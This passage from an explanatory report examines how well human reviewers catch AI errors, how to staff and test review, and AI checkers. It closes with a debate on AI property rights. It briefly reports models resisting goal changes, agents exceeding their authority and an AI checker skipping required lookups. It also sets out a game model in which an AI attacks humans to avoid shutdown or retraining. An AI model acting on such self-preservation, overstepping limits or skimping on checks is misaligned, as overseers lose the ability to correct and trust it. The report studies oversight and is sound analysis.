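The largest of these experiments comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

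Anthropic published these figures to support an automated check that it offers in place of human approval, so an independent repeat would be useful. The testers worked in a test environment, and developers may be more careful with their own files. In normal use, people approve 97% of permission requests, but careful people would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, perhaps because plans are easier to judge than single commands or contain more to disagree with.

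Members of the public did better in an experiment on everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action let through 40% of these oversteps.

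That figure depends on what counts as an error. Thirty of the 34 allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. If that call isn't counted as an error, the share falls to 32%.

Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule told the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. The group chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they let through 60% of all excessive actions. The comparison between groups is less reliable than the 40% figure, because Yan added people to the second group after the initial random assignment.

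In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied subtler mistakes. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent to write short functions. Some of the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

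Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect, but some of that time was presumably spent on the repair.

A visible failure made people more alert, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that occasional visible failures won't keep reviewers attentive. Feedback may work better. Participants fixed 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions performed, although practice could also explain the improvement.

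### Advice, time pressure and explanations

Wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors in much the same way. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had training in AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a model. Half of the doctors received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice contained no planted errors.

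In a 2024 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. A time limit didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Reviewers can miss an agent's errors even when they can see how it reached its answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) showed people the steps taken by a web-browsing agent, in three studies of 12 people each. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had guessed the price of a youth ticket, and only three of the six users noticed. The agent had displayed all its steps, but users found the record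 long and repetitive.

The second study compared shorter displays. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the displays may not explain the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. In the third study, a new interface built on the list helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

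The earlier insurance example looks optimistic compared with these results. In that example, an AI agent refused 300 valid claims and passed them to human handlers, who corrected all but 15 of the refusals. The table applies the experiments' catch rates to the same 300 claims.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors caught | Valid claims still refused, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers approving commands | 14% | 259 |
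| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people checking code | 39% | 182 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | 12 technology workers checking answers | 39% to 65%, depending on the display | 183 to 104 |
| Yan | 34 members of the public approving every action | 60% | 121 |

None of these people were claims handlers, and an experienced handler with the whole file might do much better. But even at the best rate in the table, about seven times as many families would be left with a wrongful refusal as in the earlier example.

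### Human–AI pairs compared with either alone

Reviewers can also introduce errors by overruling a system that was right. To measure the overall effect, researchers compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

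The gap was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the pairs would be about 2.3 points behind. They did beat people working alone, with a *g* of 0.64.

The average conceals a large difference between tasks. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI's advice produced a pair that beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both effects:

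| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the machine's. If so, people are worst at supervising AI on the tasks where it outperforms them.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Working with AI improved human performance by 0.53. But in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. The results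 also varied widely between experiments. The general pattern is still fairly credible because it matches the 2024 analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. The 2026 finding was exploratory and doesn't establish cause. It could be true even if the reviewers in the aquarium study were misled, since an explanation may help people with most answers while making the wrong ones more convincing.

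These findings mean that accuracy is a good reason to legally require human sign-off mainly where people are still better than the AI. Where the AI is better, giving a human the final say will probably reduce accuracy on average. That could still be worthwhile if the reviewer prevents a few disastrous mistakes, because an average counts minor and disastrous errors of the same kind equally. The 2026 analysis also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. For example, an insurer could have the handler check whether the plumber's report is genuine instead of repeating the agent's reading of the policy.

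### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it with anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. A handler who reads "refuse" at the top of a file may look for reasons to refuse.

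Rare errors are harder to spot than common ones. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a particular kind of object. People missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of an AI system's errors after it improves from ten errors in 100 cases to one.

People who approve many requests can also stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) kept approving requests partly out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, so a long record of approvals doesn't prove that they trusted the agent. Many people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files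 and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

Sometimes reviewers aren't shown enough to evaluate a request. In 31 of the same reports, the request for approval showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but its effects depend on the code in setup.py, which the request doesn't show. A claims handler has the same problem if she sees a fraud score of 87 but none of the evidence behind it.

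People who rely on automation may also lose the skill they need to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators who rarely do the work themselves are least prepared to take over when the machine fails. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22% after their clinics introduced AI for other patients. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

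Reviewers often have good reasons of their own to agree with the system. Approving its decision takes one click, but rejecting it usually requires an explanation. If a claims handler pays a claim that the system flagged as fraud, and the system was right, her manager will ask why she ignored the warning. If she follows the system and it is wrong, she can blame the system. Careless approvals can also have a lasting effect, because developers may use them to train later systems. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop.

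Most of this evidence comes from experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial tasks or abstract argument. Experiments rarely reproduce the workloads and incentives that employers set, and these can matter more than a reviewer's psychology.

### Cigna's claim refusals

Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a program called PxDx to check claims against a list of the tests and procedures it covered for each diagnosis. If a claim didn't match the list, a company doctor signed a refusal. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that he could submit 50 refusals in ten seconds.

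Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the program was simple sorting technology, not AI, and sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the review took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill, however, and ProPublica found that Cigna had expected only about 5% of them to appeal.

In July 2023, patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in federal court in California. They argued that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that a signature on a batch of refusals did not count as such a decision. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

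No doctor can examine a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds, so the signature added almost nothing to the program's decision. Better training or a clearer display would not have changed this, because the doctors weren't opening the files. The 1.2-second figure doesn't measure how many refusals were wrong, since a mismatched code may be a good reason not to pay.

### Robodebt

Australia's government went further and largely removed human checking. Between 2015 and 2019, it used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for welfare overpayments by comparing tax records with the income people had reported. The tax records gave income for a whole year, but entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so the scheme spread annual income evenly across the year's fortnights.

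Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits. Her income for the year is A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She therefore appears to have hidden earnings while on benefits, and she gets a demand for repayment.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Under the scheme, letter recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated from averaged income was unlawful. It had claimed more than A$1.7 billion in this way from about 433,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed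 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so it is weak evidence of how well people can check AI. But it shows that human review can be valuable when the reviewer has independent evidence. An official who looked at the woman's payslips would have seen at once that she owed nothing, whereas one who saw only the averaged figure and had a second or two to approve it would probably have sent the letter.

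### The moral crumple zone

When review fails, the reviewer may take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

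In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

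Vasquez was at fault, but her inattention was also predictable. Federal investigators criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Green similarly argues that government oversight policies let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for harmful algorithms. A sign-off law could also let deployers avoid responsibility if it punished a claims handler for missing errors that few people would catch in the time her employer gave her. The deployer sets the workload, so it should normally be responsible for the result.

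### Other purposes of a human reviewer

The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. A human may also treat the affected person with dignity, give reasons, take responsibility, slow the process down or take over in an emergency. They criticise lawmakers for requiring a human without deciding which of these jobs the human should do. Someone who can comfort a family may be poor at spotting a coding error, and vice versa.

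This is a good answer to the meta-analyses and the experiments with planted errors, because those studies measure performance on a task, not whether the affected person got a hearing. But it doesn't justify the kind of review Cigna's doctors carried out. A doctor who signs after 1.2 seconds gives the patient no hearing, causes no useful delay, and can't explain a refusal she hasn't read. Loss of skill is also a problem for anyone expected to take over in an emergency.

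Some of these purposes don't need a reviewer. If a legislature wants delay, it can require 48 hours to pass before a refusal takes effect. That costs less than paying someone to click "approve", and the delay can't be rushed. If the legislature wants someone to be responsible, it can make the insurer liable whether or not a person signed.

Protecting dignity is different, because software can't provide a human hearing. But the person who hears the family doesn't need to find one error in a hundred files, since the family will point out what they think went wrong. A right to a human hearing after a refusal may therefore protect dignity better than having a person silently approve the decision beforehand.

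## Staffing and testing a human review

A deployer that relies on people to correct an AI system's errors can calculate in advance how many reviewers to employ, but it has to test them to find out how many errors they remove.

### The staffing calculation

In an illustrative case, an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. Reviewing each decision for six minutes takes 1,000 hours a day. If each reviewer can do this for six hours a day, the deployer needs about 167 reviewers.

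If the reviewers catch 40% of the errors, which is within the range of the experiments described earlier, they correct 200 and miss 300. If they also wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 190 errors. That leaves 490 wrong decisions a day, compared with 500 without review.

Review at these rates reduces errors only if more than about 4.8% of the decisions are wrong. If a better system made 400 errors a day instead of 500, the same 167 reviewers would correct 160 and add 192, leaving 432 errors a day, 32 more than with no review.

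The table compares three ways to improve the result.

| Arrangement | Errors missed | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left | Reviewers, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Review of every case | 300 | 190 | 490 | 167 |
| Catch rate rises from 40% to 60% | 200 | 190 | 390 | 167 |
| Wrong reversals fall from 2% to 1% | 300 | 95 | 395 | 167 |
| Review of 2,000 flagged cases that contain 400 of the errors | 340 | 32 | 372 | 33 |

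Reviewing selected cases helps most and needs a fifth of the staff. If the deployer used some of the savings to double the time per case, and this raised the catch rate to 60%, 67 reviewers would leave 292 wrong decisions uncorrected.

The result depends on how well the flags pick out errors. A random selection of 2,000 cases would contain only 100 errors, and reviewing those cases would leave 498 wrong decisions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. At 10,000 decisions a day, the first would need 16 more reviewers than the second.

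Even good flagging systems miss some errors. In *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists*, an AI system classed 29,625 cervical smears as negative, but specialists found uncertain or low-grade abnormalities in about 500 of them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated case reviews for SNAP, the American food benefit programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors, while adding ordinary review brought 25 to the target. A deployer that reviews flagged cases should therefore also review a random sample of the rest.

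### Running a seeded-error test

A seeded-error test adds known errors to the material reviewers check and measures how many they catch. Many airports do this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise seldom get, because real weapons are rare.

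AI companies have used planted failures mainly to test software. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that outside testers used them on the AI monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody had published a comparable test of the human reviewers who handle what those monitors flag.

**Choosing the errors.** The tester can invent cases or reuse old ones. For old cases, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) advises working out the right answer with ample time and resources, then comparing it with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The errors should resemble those the system makes, including subtle ones, because a test with only obvious errors overstates how well reviewers perform.

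Some of the errors planted to test reviewers should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran several AI tools on them. Together the tools found 93, and the seven they missed all involved deleted information. People may have similar trouble, since a missing document leaves nothing on the page to notice.

Reviewers can know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. A test case needs an ordinary reference number and format, and if the reviewer approves it, the deployer must intercept it so that no real family receives a test refusal.

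The tester should also spread the errors out, because people tend to miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. Adding 200 errors in one day would raise the error rate in the example from 5% to almost 7% and could make reviewers more alert than usual. Adding ten a day for 20 days would barely change the rate.

If people review only flagged cases, testers must seed the errors before the flagging step. If flagging picks up 80% of the seeded errors and reviewers catch 40% of those, the whole process catches 32%.

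The test should also check what happens after a reviewer rejects a decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking that a rejection blocks every route to the action and that a modified action needs new approval, an audit that the author's own approval queue failed.

**Sample size.** If reviewers catch 80 of 200 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200), or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 33% and 47%. At the same catch rate, the margin would be about 14 points with 50 errors and about 3 points with 800.

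This formula assumes that the results are independent. If 20 reviewers each get ten of the errors, a few careless people can affect the result a lot. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, the margin grows from 7 points to about 9. Spreading the errors over all 167 reviewers is better, although one or two errors each are too few to identify the careless reviewers.

A regulator that only wants to know whether a problem exists can use a smaller sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of the items would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1% would fail, the same chance requires about 460 audits.

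A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error, so the deployer also has to count wrong reversals, for instance by having experienced staff recheck a sample of the decisions that reviewers overturned. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI error checker in both ways, by having people verify the problems it had flagged and by planting errors to measure how many it missed.

### What the override rate leaves out

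The override rate is the share of the system's decisions that reviewers reverse. In the example they reverse 390 of 10,000, or 3.9%. Reviewers of very different quality could produce the same figure:

| How reviewers choose the 390 reversals | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| They reverse only wrong decisions | 390 | 0 | 110 |
| As in the example | 200 | 190 | 490 |
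| At random | about 20 | about 370 | about 850 |

An override rate of zero is more informative because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it. A high rate can indicate a problem with the system itself. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly.

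The deployer should therefore record several things besides the override rate, including the time spent on each case. An average of six minutes could mean that a reviewer spent 11 minutes on half of the files and one minute on the rest. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish how thorough people think they were, what they did to check, and whether they dealt with the planted defect. Time is a measure of the second kind, and only the third measures whether the review worked.

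If reviewers give written reasons for approvals as well as reversals, an auditor can see whether those reasons refer to evidence in the file or repeat the same sentence each time.

Reversals on appeal show which errors got past the reviewers, but only in the cases people appealed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that people may not file because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences, so a low number of appeals is not evidence of good decisions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether people found each defect during review, after review, or after the output was in use. If they found most defects after review, the reviewers are missing errors that others can find.

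### Remedies for weak review

Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the system's can't simply copy it. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think for themselves, including one that asked for their own decision first. They found that these designs reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but participants liked them less.

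*Bias by Necessity* (2026) also found that a suggested number influenced people's estimates less when it came after the background information than before it. This finding is weaker support because the effect size the paper reports doesn't match its averages.

The AI's answer still influences reviewers who have already made their own estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. Their own estimate had a weight of 0.57 in the final answer and the AI's had 0.41. Under time pressure, the two weights were almost equal.

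Deciding first also takes longer. At ten minutes a case, the example would need 278 reviewers instead of 167. The deployer could have reviewers decide first in a random tenth of cases, which would take about 11 extra people. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for humans anyway, to maintain their skills.

**Double review.** A second reviewer can make the result worse. Suppose two people review every case independently, at the rates in the example, and either can reverse a decision. They miss 180 errors and overturn 376 correct decisions, leaving 556 wrong decisions. If both must agree to a reversal, they miss 420 errors and overturn about four correct decisions, leaving 424 wrong.

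The deployer can get the second result with fewer staff by sending only the 390 reversals for a second review, which takes 39 hours a day, or about seven people. As with biometric matches, the second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's answer.

Having a second reviewer recheck a random sample of approved decisions mainly measures quality. A sample of 500 would contain about 16 errors, and a second reviewer with the same catch rate as the first would find six. But if reviewers don't know which cases someone will recheck, they have a reason to take care with all of them. American laboratories already recheck at least 10% of the cervical smears that a screener has judged negative.

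**Caseload limits.** With 100 reviewers instead of 167, each case in the example would get 3.6 minutes. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* cites research by Elsheikh and colleagues on laboratory staff, in which cutting the time per slide from 5 minutes to 3.7 raised the false-negative rate from 3.8% to 7.0%. This is fairly direct evidence that workload affects accuracy, though the research involved slides rather than claims files.

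Some laws already limit workloads. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits airport screeners to viewing X-ray images for 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. If reviewers had to follow this pattern within their six hours, the deployer would need 250 of them instead of 167.

Regulators should be careful about raising a limit on reviewers' workload on the grounds that software helps them. The US limit for cervical smears was 100 slides a day, but CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the Food and Drug Administration allowed 200 with the first approved imaging device.

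A limit also needs a rule for what happens when the queue is too long. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once reviewers persistently receive more work than they can handle, and that the remedy is to limit what enters the queue. For an AI agent, this means slowing or pausing it until the reviewers catch up.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that changing people's incentives reduced their overreliance on AI advice and improved the joint human-AI result. A deployer could reward reviewers for catching seeded errors, but it would also have to count wrong reversals against them, or they could earn the reward by rejecting everything.

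### A second AI system as checker

A second AI system can check all 10,000 decisions without fatigue and select the cases that people review. But its performance varies with the model and the instructions. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

AI checkers can also skip the work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave a model financial drafts to check, some with one wrong figure, and a tool for looking up the original statements. When the instructions gave the error rate as 2%, the model looked up nothing in three out of four cases. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error, so a deployer should require the lookups instead of letting the model decide whether to do them.

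Shared errors are a more serious risk. If a checker's mistakes were independent of the first system's and it caught 70% of the 500 errors, it would find 350. But if it shares the first system's blind spot for half of them, it would find only 70% of the other 250, or 175. The deployer might still take the two systems' agreement as strong evidence that the remaining decisions are right.

An AI checker bought from another company may still share the errors of the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models as judges of other models' answers, found about as much correlation between models from different providers as between models from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026)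 compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the two kinds tended to make mistakes on the same cases.

A seeded-error test can conceal this problem, because a person may invent errors that the checker finds easily and the first system would never make. The test should include real mistakes that customers, courts or human experts discovered in the first system's decisions. An AI checker is most useful for directing human attention, as long as people also review a random sample of the decisions that both systems accepted.

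### When to suspend the system

eCFR's *Title 42* requires people who screen cervical smears in the United States to take a ten-slide test every year and score at least 90%. Anyone who fails takes another within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must provide training and have someone re-examine all of that person's new slides. After a third, the screener must stop screening until they have completed at least 35 hours of further education and passed a 20-slide test.

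A law on AI decisions could use similar steps, but it should test the whole review process, because the deployer sets the workload. The pass mark should depend on how many wrong decisions the law allows. Suppose it allows 300 a day in the example, and the deployer has cut wrong reversals to 1%, or 95. Reviewers can then miss at most 205 of the 500 errors, so they must catch at least 59%.

The deployer should suspend the system's decision authority if the whole margin of error is below that mark. This applies if reviewers catch 80 of 200 errors, because the top of the range is then 47%. If they catch 110 of 200, or 55%, the range includes 59%, and the deployer should repeat the test with more errors. In the meantime, a second person should recheck the decisions that could do the most harm. For irreversible decisions, a stricter law could require the bottom of the range to be above the mark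 before the system starts work.

The deployer should also suspend the system if its own error rate rises so high that good reviewers can't bring the total below 300, or if a test shows that reviewers routinely miss an error that could kill or ruin someone.

Suspending the system requires people who can take over its decisions. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, suggests moving to manual or mixed processing when automated decisions miss the agreed standard. If deciding a case from scratch takes 15 minutes, deciding all 10,000 would take about 417 people, far more than the deployer has. But if 2,000 of the decisions are refusals and only refusals can do serious harm, 83 people could decide those cases while the system continued to approve the rest.

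## Whether AI systems should be allowed to own property

Legal limits and human sign-off restrict what an AI system does on someone else's behalf. A system that owned property could also act for itself, using money that no one else had the right to take back. Supporters think ownership would give AI systems a reason to cooperate with people, while opponents think it would let them become rich enough that they no longer needed people.

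The debate often confuses whether an AI system has interests, whether ownership would be useful, and whether it would be safe. Existing law treats these questions separately. A company can own property because that is useful, even though it has no feelings. Dogs and babies both have interests, but a dog can't own property, while a baby can inherit a fortune that a trustee manages because the baby can't do so safely.

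### Interests and usefulness

Nobody has established whether any AI system has interests. According to the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says that current systems aren't conscious and can't suffer, while Anthropic treats Claude's consciousness as uncertain. In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) doubt that tests alone could settle whether an AI is conscious, because someone would still have to decide whether what the tests measured was consciousness.

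*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) explains that wrongly denying rights to an AI and wrongly granting them could both be serious mistakes. If people deny rights to an AI that is a person, they may delete it to save $10 a month. If they give full rights to an AI that isn't a person, they may sacrifice real human interests for nothing, and even a safety test could count as a violation of its rights.

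Having interests doesn't by itself mean an AI needs to own property, though. A law against cruelty could protect an AI that suffers, as such laws protect animals. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest a closer connection between interests and property: if AI systems know their own interests better than people do, the freedom to pursue their own goals may help them more than welfare rules that people write.

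An AI agent doesn't need to own property to do most everyday business, since it can already buy supplies using its owner's account. Its own funds could in principle compensate people it harmed, but the law can require the human owner to pay instead. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane et al., 2024) warns that robot rights could shield today's harmful AI from legal accountability. For example, a company might put a few assets in a risky system's name and claim that victims can sue only the system.

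### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein's main argument is about safety and doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. They consider a future AI that can plan strategically, has goals its makers did not intend, and might win a conflict with humanity but can't be sure of it. Under current law, such a system would be property, so its owner could delete it, retrain it and keep everything it earned.

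They model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs, who can each attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutting the AI down or retraining it. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first. The exact numbers are arbitrary, and the argument depends on how they compare.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
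|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Either way, the AI does better by attacking, and so do humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

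A right not to be deleted helps only sometimes. If the right means that an AI that obeys while humans exploit it gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500, the AI prefers obeying to attacking, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement works, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, with only 3,999 to share. Humans also lose something every time they honour the right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will.

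Salib and Goldstein therefore turn to contracts. Suppose an AI offers to design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court to enforce the deal, each side does better by cheating. An enforceable contract changes that:

| | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 3 each | 3 each |
| One keeps it, the other cheats | 0 for the one who keeps it, 5 for the cheat | 2 each |
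| Both cheat | 1 each | 1 each |

The court makes the cheat pay damages, so the payoff for cheating an honest partner is 2 instead of 5. Keeping the deal is now the better choice whatever the other side does. The AI also needs property rights to protect its earnings from confiscation, and the right to sue people who damage it. Companies can already make contracts, own property and sue.

A single trade worth 3 can't compete with an attack worth 5,000, but the players can trade again and again, while a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. The larger game then looks like this:

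| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI keeps trading** | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

If each side expects the other to keep trading, neither gains by attacking. A contract that only promised peace wouldn't achieve this, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, because a player who expects an attack does better to attack too. The players need less trust when trade is worth more. If trade is worth 10,000 to each side, the AI should keep trading unless it puts the chance of a human attack above about 83%. If trade is worth only 5,100, a 10% chance is enough to make attacking better. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AI systems become dangerous, partly to show that humans intend to cooperate.

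### What the argument assumes

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The AI has goals of its own and acts strategically to achieve them. Otherwise, a reward it can keep gives it no reason to behave.
- Courts enforce the AI's contracts against people, and governments don't confiscate or tax away what it earns.
- People continue to have something worth buying.
- Neither side can win a conflict cheaply and safely.
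- Nobody knows which trade will be the last. If they did, each side would want to attack just before it, and expecting that would undermine the earlier trades too.

The first assumption may hold for future systems, but current evidence for it is limited. In tests, models have resisted having their goals changed, and agents have exceeded their authority in real incidents. Neither behavior shows that a system has stable goals it would save money for over several years.

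People might still have something to sell even if AI did every job better. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI could likewise hire people to maintain its servers while it did something more valuable.

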